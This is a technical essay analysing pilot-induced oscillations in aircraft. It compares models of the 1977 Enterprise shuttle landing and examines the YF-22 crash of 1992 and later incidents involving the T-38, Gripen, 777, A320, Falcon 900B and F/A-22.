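Smith found that saturation adds about 50 degrees of lag to the pitch-rate response, and about 70 degrees to the attitude response at the largest inputs. Haise was on the edge of full saturation, so he may have encountered less lag. A larger stick movement also lowers the pilot gain needed for an oscillation, mainly because the shaping supplies more of the gain.

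Adding a tenth of a second of dead time cut the pilot gain needed for an oscillation by at least half. In the earlier example, with a total delay of 0.3 seconds, another 0.1 would lower the limit by only a quarter. Much of the difference probably comes from assuming that the pilot adds no delay, which makes a tenth of a second a large addition to the aircraft's own lag. Smith also placed the dead time inside the control system's feedback loop, so it made the aircraft respond more strongly at the frequencies where oscillations start. With 0.4 seconds of dead time, the response to a given stick movement peaked at 2.5 to 3 radians per second.

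For a dead time of 0.1 seconds, the calculated frequency of oscillation was about 3.5 radians per second, close to the recorded one.

### Did the rate limit matter?

In *Analyses of Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Conditions*, a study for NASA, Teper, DiMarco and colleagues (1981) at the consulting firm Systems Technology also reproduced the same frequency, but without any rate limit. They found two oscillations in the recordings of the landing, one in pitch at 3.4 radians per second and a slower one in altitude at 1.9 radians per second. Both kept a steady size for the last eight to ten seconds.

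The model pilot had a reaction delay and some ability to anticipate. An inner loop held the nose angle, and an outer loop corrected height by changing the target nose angle. The inner loop became unstable at a gain of slightly less than 3.5 radians per second, and near that gain the highest stable gain on height was about 1.8. To control height more tightly, the pilot also had to control the nose angle more tightly, which pushed both loops towards their limits. Near those limits, the gain on height could vary by only about 15 percent before one of the loops became unstable. The pilot could restore stability only by reducing both gains together, which would be hard for someone who had not noticed the oscillation.

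Teper and colleagues concluded that rate limiting played little or no role in the pitch oscillation, which would make the event Category I. Smith attributed a substantial role to it, which would make the event Category II. Matching the frequency cannot show which account is right, because each model includes a lag that the other omits. Smith gave the actuator a rate limit and the pilot no delay, while Teper and colleagues did the opposite. The partial saturation in the recordings suggests that ordinary delay had already brought the loop close to instability and that the rate limit reduced its stability further.

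The disagreement is only about pitch. Everyone agrees that the rate limit caused the trouble in roll, where the elevons were already moving at their maximum speed. Teper and colleagues doubted that the limit started the pitch oscillation, but they found that their proposed improvements worked much better if the surfaces could also move faster.

### How long was the delay?

Published figures for the shuttle's delay run from a tenth of a second to about half a second. They are estimates of different things.

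| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Smith | a dead time added to the model to stand for computing and for reading the stick only 12.5 times a second |
| 0.235 s | Powers | the Orbiter's delay between pilot input and response |
| 0.264 s | Teper and colleagues | the plain delay in a simplified model fitted to the pitch response of aircraft and control system |
| up to 0.38 s | an Air Force evaluation of 1978, cited by Smith | the equivalent delay that may have been present in the pitch control loop |
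| about 0.5 s | Powers | the time before a pilot in the cockpit can detect any vertical motion |

None of these figures includes the pilot's reaction time. *Comparison of analytical predictions of longitudinal short period pilot-induced oscillations* calculates how much combined delay from the pilot and control system the Orbiter can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Comparing that limit with 0.264 seconds would therefore make the shuttle look safer than it was.

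The crossover model gives a rough estimate of how much delay came from the pilot and how much from the aircraft. An oscillation of 3.4 radians per second at the stability limit corresponds to a loop delay of 0.46 seconds. If the aircraft contributed 0.264 seconds of that, or more than half, the pilot contributed about 0.2 seconds, which is believable for a person reacting to errors. This is only a plausibility check, because it assumes that the pilot cancelled the aircraft's other lags and that rate limiting added no delay.

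The YF-12, a large supersonic jet, had flown the Orbiter's approach and landing without problems. Teper and colleagues fitted the same simplified model to it and found a delay of 0.093 seconds. Apart from stick sensitivity, the two aircraft's pitch responses were nearly the same size up to about 5 radians per second, but at 4 radians per second the Orbiter's response lagged about 50 degrees further behind. The YF-12 pilot also sat well forward of the centre of rotation, where changes of path were easier to control. In the analysis, the same model pilot could correct height at 2 radians per second with moderate effort in the YF-12, but only at the edge of instability in the Orbiter.

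Powers attributes the Orbiter's delay to the actuators, the digital computers' sampling and computing time, and the filters that keep the control system from making the structure vibrate, which were needed because the feedback gain was high.

### The warnings

Smith writes that earlier investigations had predicted the shuttle's susceptibility to PIO, citing an analysis based on its aerodynamics and a set of simulator studies, but it is unclear how early these warnings came. The report he cites for the analysis is dated August 1979, almost two years after the flight, though it may describe older work. The simulator studies ran alongside the landing tests, and the Air Force published them in May 1978. Some engineers probably had reason for concern by October 1977, but these sources do not show that anyone had given a clear prediction to the people planning the fifth flight.

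Anyone predicting the oscillation would have faced a good deal of reassuring evidence. Four landings had gone well and received excellent ratings. Most early landing studies had used simulators that did not move and tasks that Powers calls generally not very demanding, and they showed little sign of a problem. Designers generally did not yet appreciate the effects of delay between stick and response, and their criteria came largely from aircraft with much simpler control systems.

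Teper and colleagues point out that data from the fourth flight clearly show pitch oscillations just before touchdown, shorter and less severe than those on the next flight. The crew of the fourth flight had reported no tendency toward PIO, which fits the later finding that pilots in that cockpit could not perceive a small oscillation. Someone looking for PIO in the data might have found it in the two weeks between the flights, but the pilots' ratings gave no reason to look.

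More simulation before the flight would probably not have settled whether the Orbiter was prone to pilot-induced oscillation. Even after the flight, when NASA engineers knew what to look for, they had difficulty reproducing it on the ground. *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) reports that pilots landing in a high-quality moving simulator in 1978 mostly noticed no undesirable motion. The same landing in an aircraft modified to respond like the Orbiter revealed the tendency to oscillate. For the next round, the engineers made the task harder than any they expected in service, adding a sideways correction 100 feet above the runway and then a strong vertical gust. The ground simulator still produced milder oscillations than the aircraft did.

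A simple stationary simulator could reproduce the problem if the task was right. Teper and colleagues gave pilots nine seconds to bring a moving line, which represented the ground, to rest on a fixed mark without overshooting. Pilots did this smoothly with the YF-12's dynamics but oscillated with the Orbiter's. Powers notes that engineers using a similar method at NASA had to adjust the distance and time allowed until the oscillations matched those from the flight, so the method is useful mainly for a tendency that has already appeared. It would have been good for testing remedies in 1978 but would have given little warning in 1977.

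### What NASA changed

NASA's 1978 report found no malfunction in the flight control system but recommended changes to the aircraft and the way crews flew it. Crews should keep to the planned speed and path, and a normal landing should not need the speed brakes after the descent had been flattened out. The control system should always leave some capacity for both pitch and roll, and should be less prone to PIO. The report also recommended warning the crew when the control surfaces reached their rate limit, but Powers does not mention such a warning among the changes that followed.

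Under the revised landing task, the pilot touched down when the speed was right, wherever on the runway that was, instead of aiming for a fixed spot. A pilot who floated past the old mark a few knots fast then had no reason to force the aircraft down, so the gain stayed low. Flights with an F-8 research jet confirmed how much the task matters when there is a delay in the controls. In *Computers Take Flight*, a history of the F-8 project, Tomayko (2000) credits the project's team with helping to eliminate the problems from the landing tests.

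The engineers needed to restrain a pilot who had begun to oscillate without slowing the stick's response for everyone else. Ordinary smoothing would have removed fast movements but added lag, so the filter they adopted changes the gain instead. It estimates the frequency of the pilot's stick movements and, as that approaches the frequency of the PIO, removes the steepening part of the shaping curve. At full effect the stick is almost linear, so a larger movement no longer produces a disproportionately larger command. Powers describes the filter as protection against large oscillations near the ground and says it does not significantly improve how the Orbiter flies. Tests in the modified aircraft had shown that it reduced the tendency to oscillate in demanding tasks.

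Engineers also doubled the force needed to move the stick, partly so that pilots would feel when they were making large inputs, as Haise had not. They revised the logic that divided the elevons' speed between pitch and roll, made the pitch response slightly less sensitive, and increased the computers' sampling rate. But in the summer of 1978, during tests in the modified aircraft, a planned configuration for orbital flight was still prone to PIO when the pilot tried to control the flight path tightly near touchdown.

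The delay seems to have changed little. Powers gave it as 0.235 seconds in a paper presented after the first orbital flights, only slightly less than the 0.264 seconds that Teper and colleagues derived for the 1977 configuration, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Most of the improvement came from reducing the pilot's gain, through an easier task, a heavier stick and the filter.

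The first orbital flight landed in 1981. Powers reports acceptable manual landings in a variety of winds on the missions up to 1983, each by a different pilot. Height was still awkward to control near the ground, and engineers were studying a faster response to the stick. With that change, the nose would drop back a little when the pilot let go. This would make attitude harder to hold, which matters to a pilot who sets the final attitude and then waits for the runway.

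## Case report: the YF-22 accident of April 1992

On 25 April 1992 a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, began to oscillate in pitch 40 feet above a runway at Edwards Air Force Base and hit the ground about eight seconds later. Unlike the computers on the space shuttle Enterprise, which applied the same rules to the stick throughout its landing, the YF-22's computers changed those rules in the middle of a climb, and small stick movements suddenly produced large commands.

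Lockheed, Boeing and General Dynamics had built the YF-22 to demonstrate technology for the US Air Force's next fighter. Its engine nozzles could tilt the exhaust up or down to help the tail pitch the nose, a technique called thrust vectoring. The fullest public accounts are a case study in the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) and Dornheim's *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (1992), an Aviation Week article on the Air Force investigation that a member of a pilots' forum reposted in 2018. Both give the same main cause but differ on the rules for the flight and the simulator tests that followed.

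### From gear handle to impact

Thomas Morgenfeld, a Lockheed test pilot, had finished a test flight and was making low passes for a planned photo session. He ended the first pass with a go-around, breaking off the approach and climbing away at full power without afterburner. He raised the landing gear without incident. Two minutes later he repeated the maneuver with afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The nose began to oscillate about a second after he moved the gear handle. It went through four or five cycles in the next 7.5 seconds before the aircraft struck the runway on its belly at about 205 knots, slid 8,000 feet and burned. Morgenfeld escaped with minor injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prototype F-22 Fighter Burns After Emergency Landing*.

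Morgenfeld told investigators he had first felt "maybe a little bit of a bob". Then the nose dropped hard, and he could see a lot of runway. He saw no warning lights but assumed something had broken, so he came out of afterburner, since using it was the only thing he had done differently from the previous pass. After two more drops he gave up the climb and tried only to keep the nose from hitting first.

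Morgenfeld had been moving the stick to its stops in both directions, and investigators found no malfunction, although the Air Force's first statement had described "uncommanded oscillations". When he saw the recordings several days later, he was surprised by how much forward stick he had used. David Moorhouse, who led the engineering evaluation, said that pilots in a PIO are almost by definition unaware of it. Haise had missed a pitch oscillation on Enterprise because it was too small to feel, whereas Morgenfeld felt a violent one, mistook it for a failure, and responded in a way that kept him in the control loop.

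### What the recordings show

The National Research Council committee puts the oscillation's frequency at 0.67 cycles per second, or one cycle every 1.5 seconds. At this frequency, a control surface moving constantly at its rate limit has 0.37 seconds to travel from neutral to its furthest point.

| | Horizontal tail | Nozzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 60°/s | 40°/s |
| Furthest point of a triangular wave at 0.67 cycles per second | 22° | 15° |
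| Furthest point recorded | about 20° | about 14° |

The tail and the nozzles both reached roughly nine-tenths of the calculated maximum, so they must have spent nearly all of each cycle at their rate limits. Enterprise's elevons had probably done so for only part of each cycle. Only speed limited the tail and nozzles, and neither reached the end of its travel.

The nose rose at up to 17 degrees per second and fell at up to 26. At 205 knots, full aft stick commanded about 17 degrees per second nose-up, and full forward stick commanded 10.5 nose-down. The nose therefore fell about two and a half times as fast as the pilot could command, which suggests that the control system could no longer keep the aircraft at the commanded pitch rate.

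The oscillation seems to have slowed as it developed. Dornheim gives a period of 1.1 seconds for its early part and also mentions a period of 1.85 seconds, without specifying the cycles. For the early part, investigators measured how far each signal trailed the one before it:

- the stick trailed the pitch rate by 0.15 seconds;
- the tail trailed the stick by 0.05 seconds;
- the pitch rate trailed the tail by 0.35 seconds.

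The total is 0.55 seconds, half the early period. The saturated surfaces then added about 0.3 seconds, and the new total of 0.85 seconds would give a period of 1.7 seconds, between the committee's figure of 1.5 seconds and the longest period Dornheim reports. By the rate-limit formula, a lag of 0.3 seconds at these periods means the computers were commanding two to three times as much movement as the tail could deliver.

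Investigators cited the early lag of 180 degrees as evidence that the aircraft was "extremely susceptible to a PIO". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every sustained oscillation has a lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle, around its loop. Susceptibility depends instead on how little gain it takes to start an oscillation.

### A stick that changed under the pilot's hand

At low speed, the YF-22's stick commanded a pitch rate. The computers used one of three sets of curves relating stick movement to pitch rate, depending on whether the landing gear was down and whether thrust vectoring was on. The gear-down curves were the gentlest, and the curves for gear up with vectoring on were the steepest. Lowering the gear switched vectoring off automatically, so raising the gear with vectoring selected switched the controls from the gentlest curves to the steepest.

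| At 205 knots | Gear down | Gear up, vectoring on |
|---|---|---|
| Full forward stick (0.26 inches) | 2.6°/s nose-down | 10.5°/s nose-down |
| Full aft stick (0.52 inches) | 5.25°/s nose-up | 17.1°/s nose-up |

The designers had tuned the steep curves for flight at high altitude with the nose at a large angle to the airflow. They made the nose-down slope especially steep so that the pilot could recover quickly from beyond the stall. According to the National Research Council committee, they had neither designed nor analysed the curves for low, slow flight. Investigators concluded that the same curves would have made the aircraft just as prone to PIO even with the nozzles disconnected.

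Allowing for other factors, the investigators estimated that the aircraft became 23 to 155 percent more sensitive when Morgenfeld raised the gear, depending on the pitch rate he was commanding. In tight tracking, a 50 percent increase uses up a pilot's usual gain margin, and much of the estimated range is above that.

The committee calls the change of curves the basic trigger, but Morgenfeld had gone through the same change on the first go-around without trouble. The investigators attributed the difference to chance timing. They ruled out the extra thrust from afterburner as a factor, since it increased the nozzles' power to pitch the aircraft by only 14 percent.

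The designers had added logic called a "sump" to stop the control surfaces from jerking when the rules changed. At the change, it added an offset that exactly cancelled the jump in the command, then faded the offset out over four seconds. On the second go-around, Morgenfeld held the stick fully forward for a fifth of a second as he raised the gear. That position had commanded 2.6 degrees per second nose-down and now commanded 10.5, so the sump added a nose-up offset of about 8. Then he released the stick. The offset was still 6 or 7 degrees per second, more than full aft stick had commanded a moment earlier, and some nose-up trim added to it, so the nose rose unexpectedly. The stick was now on the steep curve, and when he pushed it fully forward for 0.3 seconds, the tail reached its rate limit.

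The sump had only delayed the jolt until the pilot moved the stick. Its offset was also fading, so the stick position needed to hold the nose steady kept shifting during the first seconds of the oscillation, which would have made it harder for him to adapt.

The committee describes the stick movements just before the oscillation as relatively small, while Dornheim reports full forward stick. Both descriptions can be right, since full forward was only a quarter of an inch from neutral. Moorhouse noted that pilots tend to make full-travel pulses more with side-mounted sticks than with large centre sticks.

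### Why thrust vectoring was on

According to the National Research Council committee, test procedures required the crew to turn thrust vectoring off at low altitude because nobody had analysed the control system for those conditions, but the flight test team did not comply. In Dornheim's account, the rule was much less clear. Neither the flight manual nor the aircraft's operating limits restricted vectoring. The only instruction was on the flight test card, which listed the steps for the flight and called for vectoring to be off for landing.

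People in the programme gave different reasons for that item. The two lead flight test engineers thought it was left over from earlier testing, meant to protect against a failure of the vectoring system near the ground. The system had proved reliable, and they would have deleted the item if anyone had asked. The flight control engineers wanted vectoring off at low altitude for "flight control reasons" but had not issued an operating limit because they knew of no specific danger. Some people did not know about the item.

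The designers had done little to find out whether there was a danger. Gerald Joyce, who led control law development for the F-22 at General Dynamics, told investigators that the team had done little simulator work with vectoring at sea level. Moorhouse said that design teams typically did not check for PIO, particularly if they expected good handling. The instruction on the card guarded against a real hazard, but the people who could have deleted it thought it was there for a different hazard, which they no longer considered serious.

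### Would a test have predicted it?

After the accident, the investigators and the designers separately applied the standard criteria for PIO. These criteria compare an aircraft's frequency response with limits drawn from earlier aircraft. The frequency response describes how strongly and how late the aircraft responds to stick movements of each frequency. The results suggested that the YF-22 was prone to PIO at low altitude with thrust vectoring on.

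The National Research Council committee reports that critics questioned this conclusion. The criteria are meant for a linear system, but the engineers had extracted the frequency response from recordings of an oscillation in which the control surfaces were saturated. The coherence was poor, meaning that a linear response to the stick explained too little of the aircraft's motion. A response measured this way also includes the lag from the rate limit, so it describes the aircraft's behavior during the accident better than its behavior one second earlier.

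The investigators also analysed four earlier go-arounds with vectoring on, which provide more useful data because no PIO had occurred. They used criteria developed by the consultant Ralph Smith (not the NASA engineer Smith who studied the Enterprise landing), which predicted a moderate PIO if the pilot tried to track pitch angle closely. Moorhouse told Dornheim that the criteria were not universally accepted but had "been validated a lot". However, Klyde and colleagues cite a review in which one of them, the Smith-Geddes criterion for pitch attitude, flagged 48 of 51 research configurations although only 17 had oscillated. Because it flagged nearly every configuration, its warning is weak evidence, and a project team that had received it before the accident could have dismissed it with some justification.

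Smith's method also assumes that a pilot in a PIO switches from responding to nose angle to responding to felt acceleration. On that assumption, Morgenfeld was responding to acceleration that lagged his input by 1.2 seconds, or 234 degrees in an oscillation with a period of 1.85 seconds. The investigators concluded that he could not have recovered without getting out of the loop. Moorhouse called the assumption controversial, but the simulator tests also supported the conclusion about recovery, so it does not depend on the assumption.

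The two accounts of those tests conflict. The committee states that piloted simulations could not recreate the event, but Dornheim reports that pilots produced an oscillation in a stationary YF-22 simulator. They started with the nose at 14 degrees and tried to bring it to 10 with the steep curves in effect. Whenever they did this aggressively, they got a large oscillation that did not die out. Its period was 1.4 seconds, close to the 1.5 seconds of the accident. When they were gentler, they settled at the new angle easily. The oscillation died out quickly if they let go of the stick.

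The most likely explanation is that the tests had different aims. A pilot repeating the go-around in a simulator has no runway 40 feet below and knows what is coming, so the pilot's gain may never rise enough to cause an oscillation. In the other tests, pilots had to capture an angle as fast as possible, which raised their gain on purpose. Those tests show that the loop could oscillate at about the right frequency, but not that the gear change and the sump would have started the oscillation. No published simulation appears to have reproduced that whole sequence.

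### Delay, gain and the rate limit

The pilot's own lag was 0.15 of the 0.55 seconds that investigators measured around the loop early on, or a little over a quarter. That figure is the lag of his stick movements behind the pitch rate. If he was responding to the nose angle, which trails the pitch rate by a quarter of a cycle, his stick movements were about an eighth of a second early. Most of the remaining delay was unavoidable, because the tail produces a pitch acceleration, and the pitch rate naturally trails that by about a quarter of a cycle. This accounts for roughly 0.27 of the 0.35 seconds between tail and pitch rate.

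The oscillation probably began mainly because the gain of the effective aircraft had changed and an unexpected pitch-up made the pilot push hard near the ground. The pilot's reaction time and the rate limit cannot explain why this go-around went differently from the earlier ones, since the reaction time was presumably much the same on all of them and the rate limit was the same. The simulator results partly support this explanation, because gentle control with the same steep curves caused no oscillation.

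Rate limiting mattered most after the first second. It added 0.3 seconds of delay, twice the pilot's own lag, and turned a brief overcorrection into an oscillation. Morgenfeld could have stopped the oscillation only by letting go of the stick 40 feet above the runway. The designers had set the limit in software, but it is unclear from the available accounts whether a faster tail would have saved the aircraft. Nobody seems to have tested the same gear change and stick movements with a higher limit.

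Gentler curves would probably have kept the tail below its rate limit on that go-around, but a strong enough disturbance can still push it to that limit. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that when an F/A-22 crossed another fighter's wake in 2004, the tail moved at its maximum rate throughout a growing pitch oscillation.

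## Other flight records, from the T-38 to the F-35

The F/A-22's oscillation in the other fighter's wake lasted little more than three seconds and loaded the roots of the wings and fins to more than 170 percent of their design limit. The aircraft was carrying two external fuel tanks, which restricted it to between +7.33 and −0.5 g (multiples of normal gravity). FlightGlobal reports peaks of +10.1 and −11.7 g. Investigators thought the pilot's inputs were appropriate for the motion he sensed, but the inputs were half a cycle out of phase with the g-forces and made the oscillation worse.

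According to the U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005), an accident board attributed the damage primarily to the flight control system, which had allowed the aircraft to exceed its limits. Several earlier wake encounters had caused no growing oscillation.

Wake turbulence also began the chain of events that destroyed an F-35A on final approach to Hill Air Force Base, Utah, in October 2022. The pilot, third to land in a formation of four, felt a slight rumbling and later ejected with minor injuries. Air Combat Command, which released the investigators' report, says the rough air caused erratic inputs to the software that calculates air data, which then gave false outputs. It does not call the accident a PIO. Still, fly-by-wire computers generally use air data to set how far a control surface moves for a given stick input, so false data could change the gain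 of the effective aircraft without any action by the pilot.

### The T-38: five g within about a cycle

The best-known early recording of a severe PIO comes from a T-38 jet trainer on 26 January 1960. The aircraft had a stability augmentation system, which moves the tail to steady the nose. The recording begins with a small, fast oscillation caused by the interaction of this system with the aircraft, while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. To stop it, the pilot switched off the system's pitch channel, then tried to correct the resulting upset by hand.

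Within about a cycle the aircraft was swinging between +5 and −5 g. The swings grew to about ±8 g, which the National Research Council committee describes as perilously near the aircraft's design limits. The oscillation ended when the pilot stopped making corrections.

The oscillation's frequency was 1.2 cycles per second, or 7.4 radians per second. In the crossover model, a pilot who reacts to each error can sustain an oscillation that fast only if the total loop delay is about 0.21 seconds, and a pilot's reaction time alone is nearly that long. So by then he was probably moving in step with the motion rather than reacting to each error. The frequency is also within the committee's range for synchronous control, 4 to 10 radians per second.

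The committee classes the event as Category III and links it to the bobweight, a weight in the stick linkage that makes the stick heavier as g increases. In steady manoeuvres this discourages the pilot from pulling too hard. In a fast oscillation the weight pulls on the stick in time with the motion, so the aircraft's motion feeds back into its controls through a second path.

### The Gripen: from a tenth of a second to eight tenths

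In 1993 a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival, the type's second crash. The pilot rolled briskly to wings level to accelerate past the crowd, and the roll command drove the control surfaces first to the end of their travel and then to their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than he expected. He reversed the stick, demanding both maximum deflection and maximum speed from the surfaces.

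The same surfaces also had to steady the aircraft, and once they were moving as fast as they could, the computers' stabilising loops stopped working. Later analysis found that the delay between the pitch stick and the aircraft's pitch acceleration had risen from under 0.1 seconds to around 0.8. The nose pitched up to a steep angle to the airflow, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody was hurt.

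If the pilot contributed 0.2 seconds, the total delay rose from 0.3 seconds to 1.0, and the highest stable crossover frequency fell from 5.2 radians per second to 1.6. A pilot who had been correcting comfortably at 3 radians per second would suddenly have been at almost twice the limit. This estimate is rough because the crossover model describes a settled loop, and this one had no time to settle. The committee treats the accident as an example of APC that ended in a divergence rather than an oscillation.

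A rate limit can delay a steady oscillation by at most a quarter of a cycle, so on its own it could add 0.7 seconds only if the period were nearly three seconds or longer. Some of the extra delay probably came from the loss of the stabilising loops.

### The 777: a cause the engineers could reproduce

On 24 July 1994, during the thirty-fifth landing of Boeing's 777 test programme, the speedbrakes came up automatically after touchdown and pushed the nose down. The pilot pulled the column back, the nose rose too far, and he pushed forward. Two more cycles followed before the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel touched the runway. The oscillation happened again later that day, when the crew raised the speedbrakes by hand.

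The oscillation had a frequency of 0.4 cycles per second. At that frequency, elevators moving constantly at their maximum rate of 40 to 45 degrees per second would travel 25 to 28 degrees either side of neutral. The recorded travel was 25 degrees one way and 30 the other, so the elevators must have been moving at their maximum rate for practically the whole event. That did not explain how the oscillation started.

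The engineers first made the trigger milder by changing the timing of the speedbrakes. They also changed how the control system handled large column reversals, which had added their own delay. They then used a simple exercise to look for the underlying weakness. After touchdown, with the nose wheel still off the ground, the pilot had to capture a target pitch angle aggressively and hold it. In the normal control mode, the nose oscillated slightly and precise capture was extremely difficult. In a simpler backup mode, the task was much easier and the nose did not oscillate.

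The main difference between the two modes was an integrator, a part of the control law that adds up the gap between the pilot's commanded response and the aircraft's actual response, and keeps moving the elevator until the gap closes. The integrator was useful in flight, but the computers kept using their in-flight rules until the nose had dropped below a set angle, so it still worked at full strength while the aircraft rolled on its main wheels. There it added low-frequency gain and considerable lag. Boeing changed the control law to cut the integrator's gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown, and in the repeat tests a pilot captured nose angles of 7.5, 6 and 5 degrees in turn with good control throughout. Boeing later added a filter on the column command.

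None of the first five pilots to fly the 777 had difficulty landing it. The fixed-base simulator had the same weakness as the aircraft, but designers had not properly tested landings in it because they assumed that no such simulator could reproduce the urgency of a real landing. When pilots did try the tracking task in the simulator, they noticed a high workload and poor accuracy but no PIO. The committee concludes that a tight enough task can replace much of the urgency. This is probably the most useful result in these cases, because engineers can apply it before anything has gone wrong.

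### The A320: a fix that had not reached the crew

On 27 April 1995, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 was approaching Washington National Airport in a gusty crosswind when it began to roll from side to side 140 feet above the ground. The captain moved his sidestick rapidly back and forth twelve times, mostly to the stops. The rolling reached about 15 degrees either way and lasted 30 seconds. He began to go around after 12 seconds, when the aircraft was below 50 feet, so most of the rolling happened after he had given up the landing. The second attempt was uneventful.

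The captain reported that the aircraft had rolled 30 degrees without any command from him. The recorder showed a roll of half that angle and control surfaces working normally, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the event was consistent with a PIO. Haise on Enterprise and Morgenfeld in the YF-22 had also misjudged what they were doing with the stick.

About ten other A320s had had similar incidents, all while landing in gusty winds with the flaps one notch short of full. Airbus had responded by recommending full flaps in turbulence and then by developing new software that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements. It told operators about both, but its bulletin did not make clear that the software mattered for handling, and neither the French nor the American authority made the software mandatory. Several airlines, mostly European, installed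 it, but Northwest did not, and its pilots did not know about the flap recommendation either.

After the incident, Northwest modified its whole fleet, and the authorities later required the change. By 1997, operators had reported no further trouble. The National Research Council committee says that events without injury or damage often escape scrutiny by government agencies, and in this case ten such events had not been enough to prompt it.

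### Olympic Airways 3838: a control column set for low speed

The deadliest of these events involved a business jet without fly-by-wire controls. On 14 September 1999, a Dassault Falcon 900B that Olympic Airways flew for the Greek government went through ten pitch oscillations in 24 seconds while descending towards Bucharest. The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000) gives the extremes as +4.7 and −3.26 g. Seven passengers died because they were not wearing seat belts and struck the ceiling and furniture. The oscillations wrecked the cabin but left the aircraft's structure undamaged, apart from a hole where a flying catering container pierced the skin.

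In the Falcon, rods connect the pilot's column to hydraulic actuators, so the pilot cannot feel the force of the air on the elevators. A device called the Arthur unit supplies artificial resistance, making the column light at low speed and heavy at high speed. If the unit fails, it goes to the low-speed setting and a warning light marked "PITCH FEEL" comes on.

The light came on during the climb out of Athens. The captain disconnected the autopilot, checked the forces on the column and reconnected it. He may have noticed nothing odd, since a light column is normal at the lower speeds of a climb. The light stayed on through the cruise and the descent, during which the speed rose from 240 to 332 knots. When the autopilot then disconnected, the column forces were still set for slow flight. The same pull moved the elevators further than usual, and each degree of elevator had more effect at the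 higher speed. The gain was therefore far higher than normal, though the delays from the pilot and computers may have been no longer than usual.

France's civil aviation authority, the DGAC, acted before anyone had established the cause. In *Speed limitations associated with Arthur Q Unit failure* (1999), it ordered crews to slow down whenever the light came on and said that a lower speed would have made the oscillations less severe. Aerodynamics supports this, since a given elevator movement at the later limit of 260 knots produces only about 60 percent of the force it produces at 332 knots.

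### Who is at fault?

The Romanian investigators listed four causal factors without ranking them:

- inadequate assessment of the risk from pitch-feel failures;
- the crew's overriding of the autopilot;
- inappropriate inputs on the column at high speed with the Arthur unit failed;
- unfastened seat belts.

The second refers to the moment before the disconnection, when the captain pulled against the autopilot. Both pilots mostly flew the Boeing 737, where a steady push or pull changes the autopilot's mode but leaves it connected. On the Falcon, the same action disconnects it. The captain had 2,213 hours on the 737-400 and 270 on the Falcon. Each pilot had flown the Falcon for five and a half hours in the previous month, though both had taken refresher training on it that summer.

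Learmount, a journalist who reported on a leaked copy of the Greek investigators' study, wrote that Alex Fischer and Akrivos Tsolakis instead named the pitch-feel malfunction as the primary cause and noted that the pilots had ignored the light, thinking it was a false warning. The pilots had some reason to think so, because the same aircraft had produced eight such warnings between 1995 and 1999, and none had led to a similar accident. According to AIN's *Manufacturers fingered in Greek Falcon 900 upset* (2007), Fischer testified in court that he "did not detect any error in pilot responses" and partly blamed air traffic controllers for their late answer to the crew's request to descend. Tsolakis blamed Dassault, whose flight manual gave no speed limit for a pitch-feel failure until after the accident.

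A second Falcon 900B oscillated in the United States 25 days later, on 9 October 1999, in what the Flight Safety Foundation (2001) describes as a similar event. The NTSB's probable cause was the copilot's improper use of the autopilot while levelling off, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999*. However, neither the autopilot's manual nor the aircraft's had an explicit warning against overriding the autopilot by hand. The manufacturer's organisation sent operators such a warning nine days after the event.

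The National Research Council committee has a general explanation for findings like this. An aircraft ordinarily stays stable under its flight control system alone, so a PIO always needs a pilot, and investigators who ask what the pilot did will always find something. With recordings and plenty of time, they can often work out a sequence of inputs that would have avoided the accident, but the committee argues that a pilot typically cannot find and fly that sequence in the seconds available. It believes that in most severe events attributed to pilot error, the coupling itself misled the pilot into making things worse.

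That is a good reason to distrust a finding of pilot error, but it does not show that the design was at fault, because the same argument would excuse any pilot in any oscillation, even a careless one. Evidence about other pilots in the same aircraft helps. This evidence is strong for the A320, because about ten other aircraft had got into the same difficulty in the same configuration, and the trouble stopped when the software changed. It is also strong for the 777. Five pilots had landed without difficulty, but the weakness could be reproduced at will once the task required precise enough control.

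The Falcon case is harder to judge. Two crews on different continents got into trouble within a month of each other after overriding the same kind of autopilot, which suggests a problem with the design or the manuals. But the Arthur unit had failed on the Greek aircraft before without anyone being hurt, so the crew's response to the failure also mattered. Fischer's claim that there was no error goes too far, unless he meant only the captain's handling of the column after the oscillation began. The design left very little room for a mistake that pilots accustomed to another aircraft were likely to make. If the crew had slowed down, the same mistake would probably have caused only bruises.

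Regulators also seem to have reached a mixed view. The 1999 order limited the aircraft's speed, while EASA's *Pilot Training* (2013), a bulletin on artificial control feel, addressed what pilots are taught about the feel system. The bulletin cited both the Romanian report and a Finnish investigation of a business jet's upset near Moscow in December 2010.

### When letting go works

The standard advice for a PIO is to release the controls, which worked on the T-38. The other events ended in various ways.

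| Event | Where it happened | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| T-38, 1960 | in flight at high speed | the pilot left the loop |
| F-14 | behind a tanker | the aircraft rolled away and the probe pulled out of the basket |
| C-17, 1993 | 15 feet above the ground | the copilot's opposing inputs, then a go-around |
| JAS 39, 1993 | low, near a crowd | the pilot ejected |
| 777, 1994 | main wheels on the runway | the other pilot, and the nose wheel's contact |
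| A320, 1995 | 140 feet and below | the rolling died out during the go-around |
| Falcon 900B, 1999 | about 15,000 feet | lower speed and a steady pull |
| F/A-22, 2004 | 8,500 feet | the flight control system cut out the pilot |

Letting go works only if the effective aircraft is stable without the pilot and has room to settle. The pilot also has to realise what is happening. In a Tornado strike aircraft, a pilot who had just taken over from the autopilot near the ground got into a combined pitch and roll oscillation. Pitch had priority over roll, so the computers did not pass on his roll commands, and his corrections did not help. He escaped by luck, because he stopped flying the aircraft while he searched the control panel for a switch.

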